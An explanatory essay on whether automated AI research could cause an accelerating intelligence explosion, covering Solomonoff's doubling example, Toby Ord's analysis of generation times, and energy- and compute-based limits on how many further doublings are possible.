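In a 1985 example by the researcher Ray Solomonoff, computers double in speed, which lets AI researchers running on them work twice as fast, so the next doubling takes half as long. If the first doubling takes 24 months, the next four take 12, 6, 3 and 1.5 months. Together, the five doublings take 46.5 months and make the computers 32 times as fast. If nothing stopped the pattern, all later doublings would fit into the next 1.5 months, and speed would become infinite four years after the start.

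Now suppose that no doubling can take less than a month, because engineers need at least that long to make and install new chips. The next doubling would have taken about three weeks but now takes a month, and so does every one after it. Acceleration therefore stops after 46.5 months, but growth continues at a doubling a month, or about 4,000-fold a year. If the technology allowed 40 doublings in all, the 35 remaining when acceleration stopped would take almost three more years.

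The example assumes that each turn of the loop multiplies speed by the same factor. If later turns brought larger gains, say twofold, then fourfold, then eightfold, growth would keep accelerating even with a fixed generation time. Ord finds equal proportional gains quite plausible, in which case growth settles into a fast exponential. He also proves that growth cannot reach infinity at a finite date, however large the gains, unless generation time shrinks towards zero fast enough. If the turns take 12, 6, 4 and 3 months and continue in that pattern, their total length still increases without limit, so growth does not reach infinity at any finite date.

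In Ord's examples, generation times in AI range from decades for a successor to today's most advanced chip-making process, to months for better training methods, to seconds for changes to the software that surrounds a model. The quickest loops improve only a small part of the system, so he expects them to run out of gains quickly if nothing else improves. Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* is more optimistic about the slower loops, arguing that better algorithms could make each training run shorter than the last, as they have made training more efficient in the past. Ord accepts that this could work for a while but expects training time to reach a minimum.

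That minimum determines how fast growth would be after the acceleration, and nobody knows how low it is. Ord suggests requiring leading AI companies to report their generation times, which would let outsiders see whether the loop was still getting shorter. In a July 2026 interview, *Toby Ord on where AGI timelines go wrong*, he thought an intelligence explosion was credible but probably would not happen.

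### How many doublings are left

Energy is the clearest limit on physical growth. People use about 20 terawatts, counting fuel as well as electricity. The Earth absorbs about 120,000 terawatts of sunlight, 6,000 times as much, so energy use would have to double between 12 and 13 times to match it. The table compares this with other possible limits.

| Ceiling | Multiple of present energy use | Doublings | Years at one a year | Years at one every two years |
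|---|---|---|---|---|
| Binder's thin panels on all land | 300 | 8 | 8 | 16 |
| Forethought's estimate for solar power on Earth | 3,000 | 12 | 12 | 23 |
| All sunlight the Earth absorbs | 6,000 | 13 | 13 | 25 |
| All the energy the Sun emits | 19 trillion | 44 | 44 | 88 |

A growth phase confined to the Earth would therefore last one or two decades at these speeds, which fits Hanson's expectation that a much faster growth mode would soon reach physical limits. The slow start adds several years. If energy output followed Binder's path at today's working hours and then doubled every 15 months, it would take about 20 years to match the sunlight the Earth absorbs.

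Growth would almost certainly slow before then, since covering all land with solar panels would leave no room for farms or forests. Nuclear power would not raise the limit much, because at 60 times present energy use, nuclear plants would release heat equal to 1 percent of the sunlight the Earth absorbs, enough to warm the planet noticeably. Industry in space could grow much further, but the Sun's output would eventually limit it too. Ord points out that expansion to other stars would be slow, and in the long run proportional only to the cube of time.

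If each unit of energy produced ten times as much, output could double a little over three more times than energy use. The number of possible doublings also depends on what is growing. Forethought calculates that 5 percent of the sunlight reaching the Earth could power 100 trillion humanoid robots. That is a billion times as many as companies had built by 2025, or 30 doublings, but most of those doublings would happen while robots were still a negligible part of the economy.

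*How Far Can AI Progress Before Hitting Effective Physical Limits?* (Davidson, Hadshar and MacAskill, 2025) estimates how much further AI's effective compute, which combines computing power with software efficiency, can grow.

| Source of progress | Possible improvement | Doublings |
|---|---|---|
| Software | 10 trillion times | 43 |
| Chip technology, current approach | 200 times | 8 |
| Chip technology, including new approaches | 1 million times | 20 |
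| Chip production with energy captured on Earth | 300,000 times | 18 |
| Chip production in space, on top of this | 1 billion times | 30 |

The estimate for chip efficiency starts from Landauer's limit, the minimum energy needed to erase one bit of information. A chip operating at this limit, with about ten erasures per calculation, could perform about 3 million times as many calculations per joule as today's chips, and more if it could avoid erasing information. The estimate for chip production multiplies a 3,000-fold increase in energy by a 100-fold increase in the share of electricity that AI chips use. That share was between 0.1 and 0.3 percent in early 2025, when the estimate was made, and companies have since used up some of the room for growth.

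The software figure is much less certain. It assumes that training a future model would take 100,000 times as many calculations as a human brain performs in a lifetime of learning, so matching the brain's efficiency would be a 100,000-fold gain. Davidson and colleagues add a further gain of 10,000-fold to a trillion-fold, because people spend little of their lives in focused study and evolution is unlikely to have found the best possible way to learn. Together, these gains amount to 30 to 56 doublings. Ord lists reasons why progress might stall earlier, including a lack of training data on things people have never written down.

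With energy captured on Earth, the three sources together allow about 80 doublings, but some would take longer than others. If software efficiency doubled every month, its 43 doublings would take less than four years. Chip production would double more slowly because it needs new factories and power plants. At one doubling a year, its 18 doublings would take 18 years.
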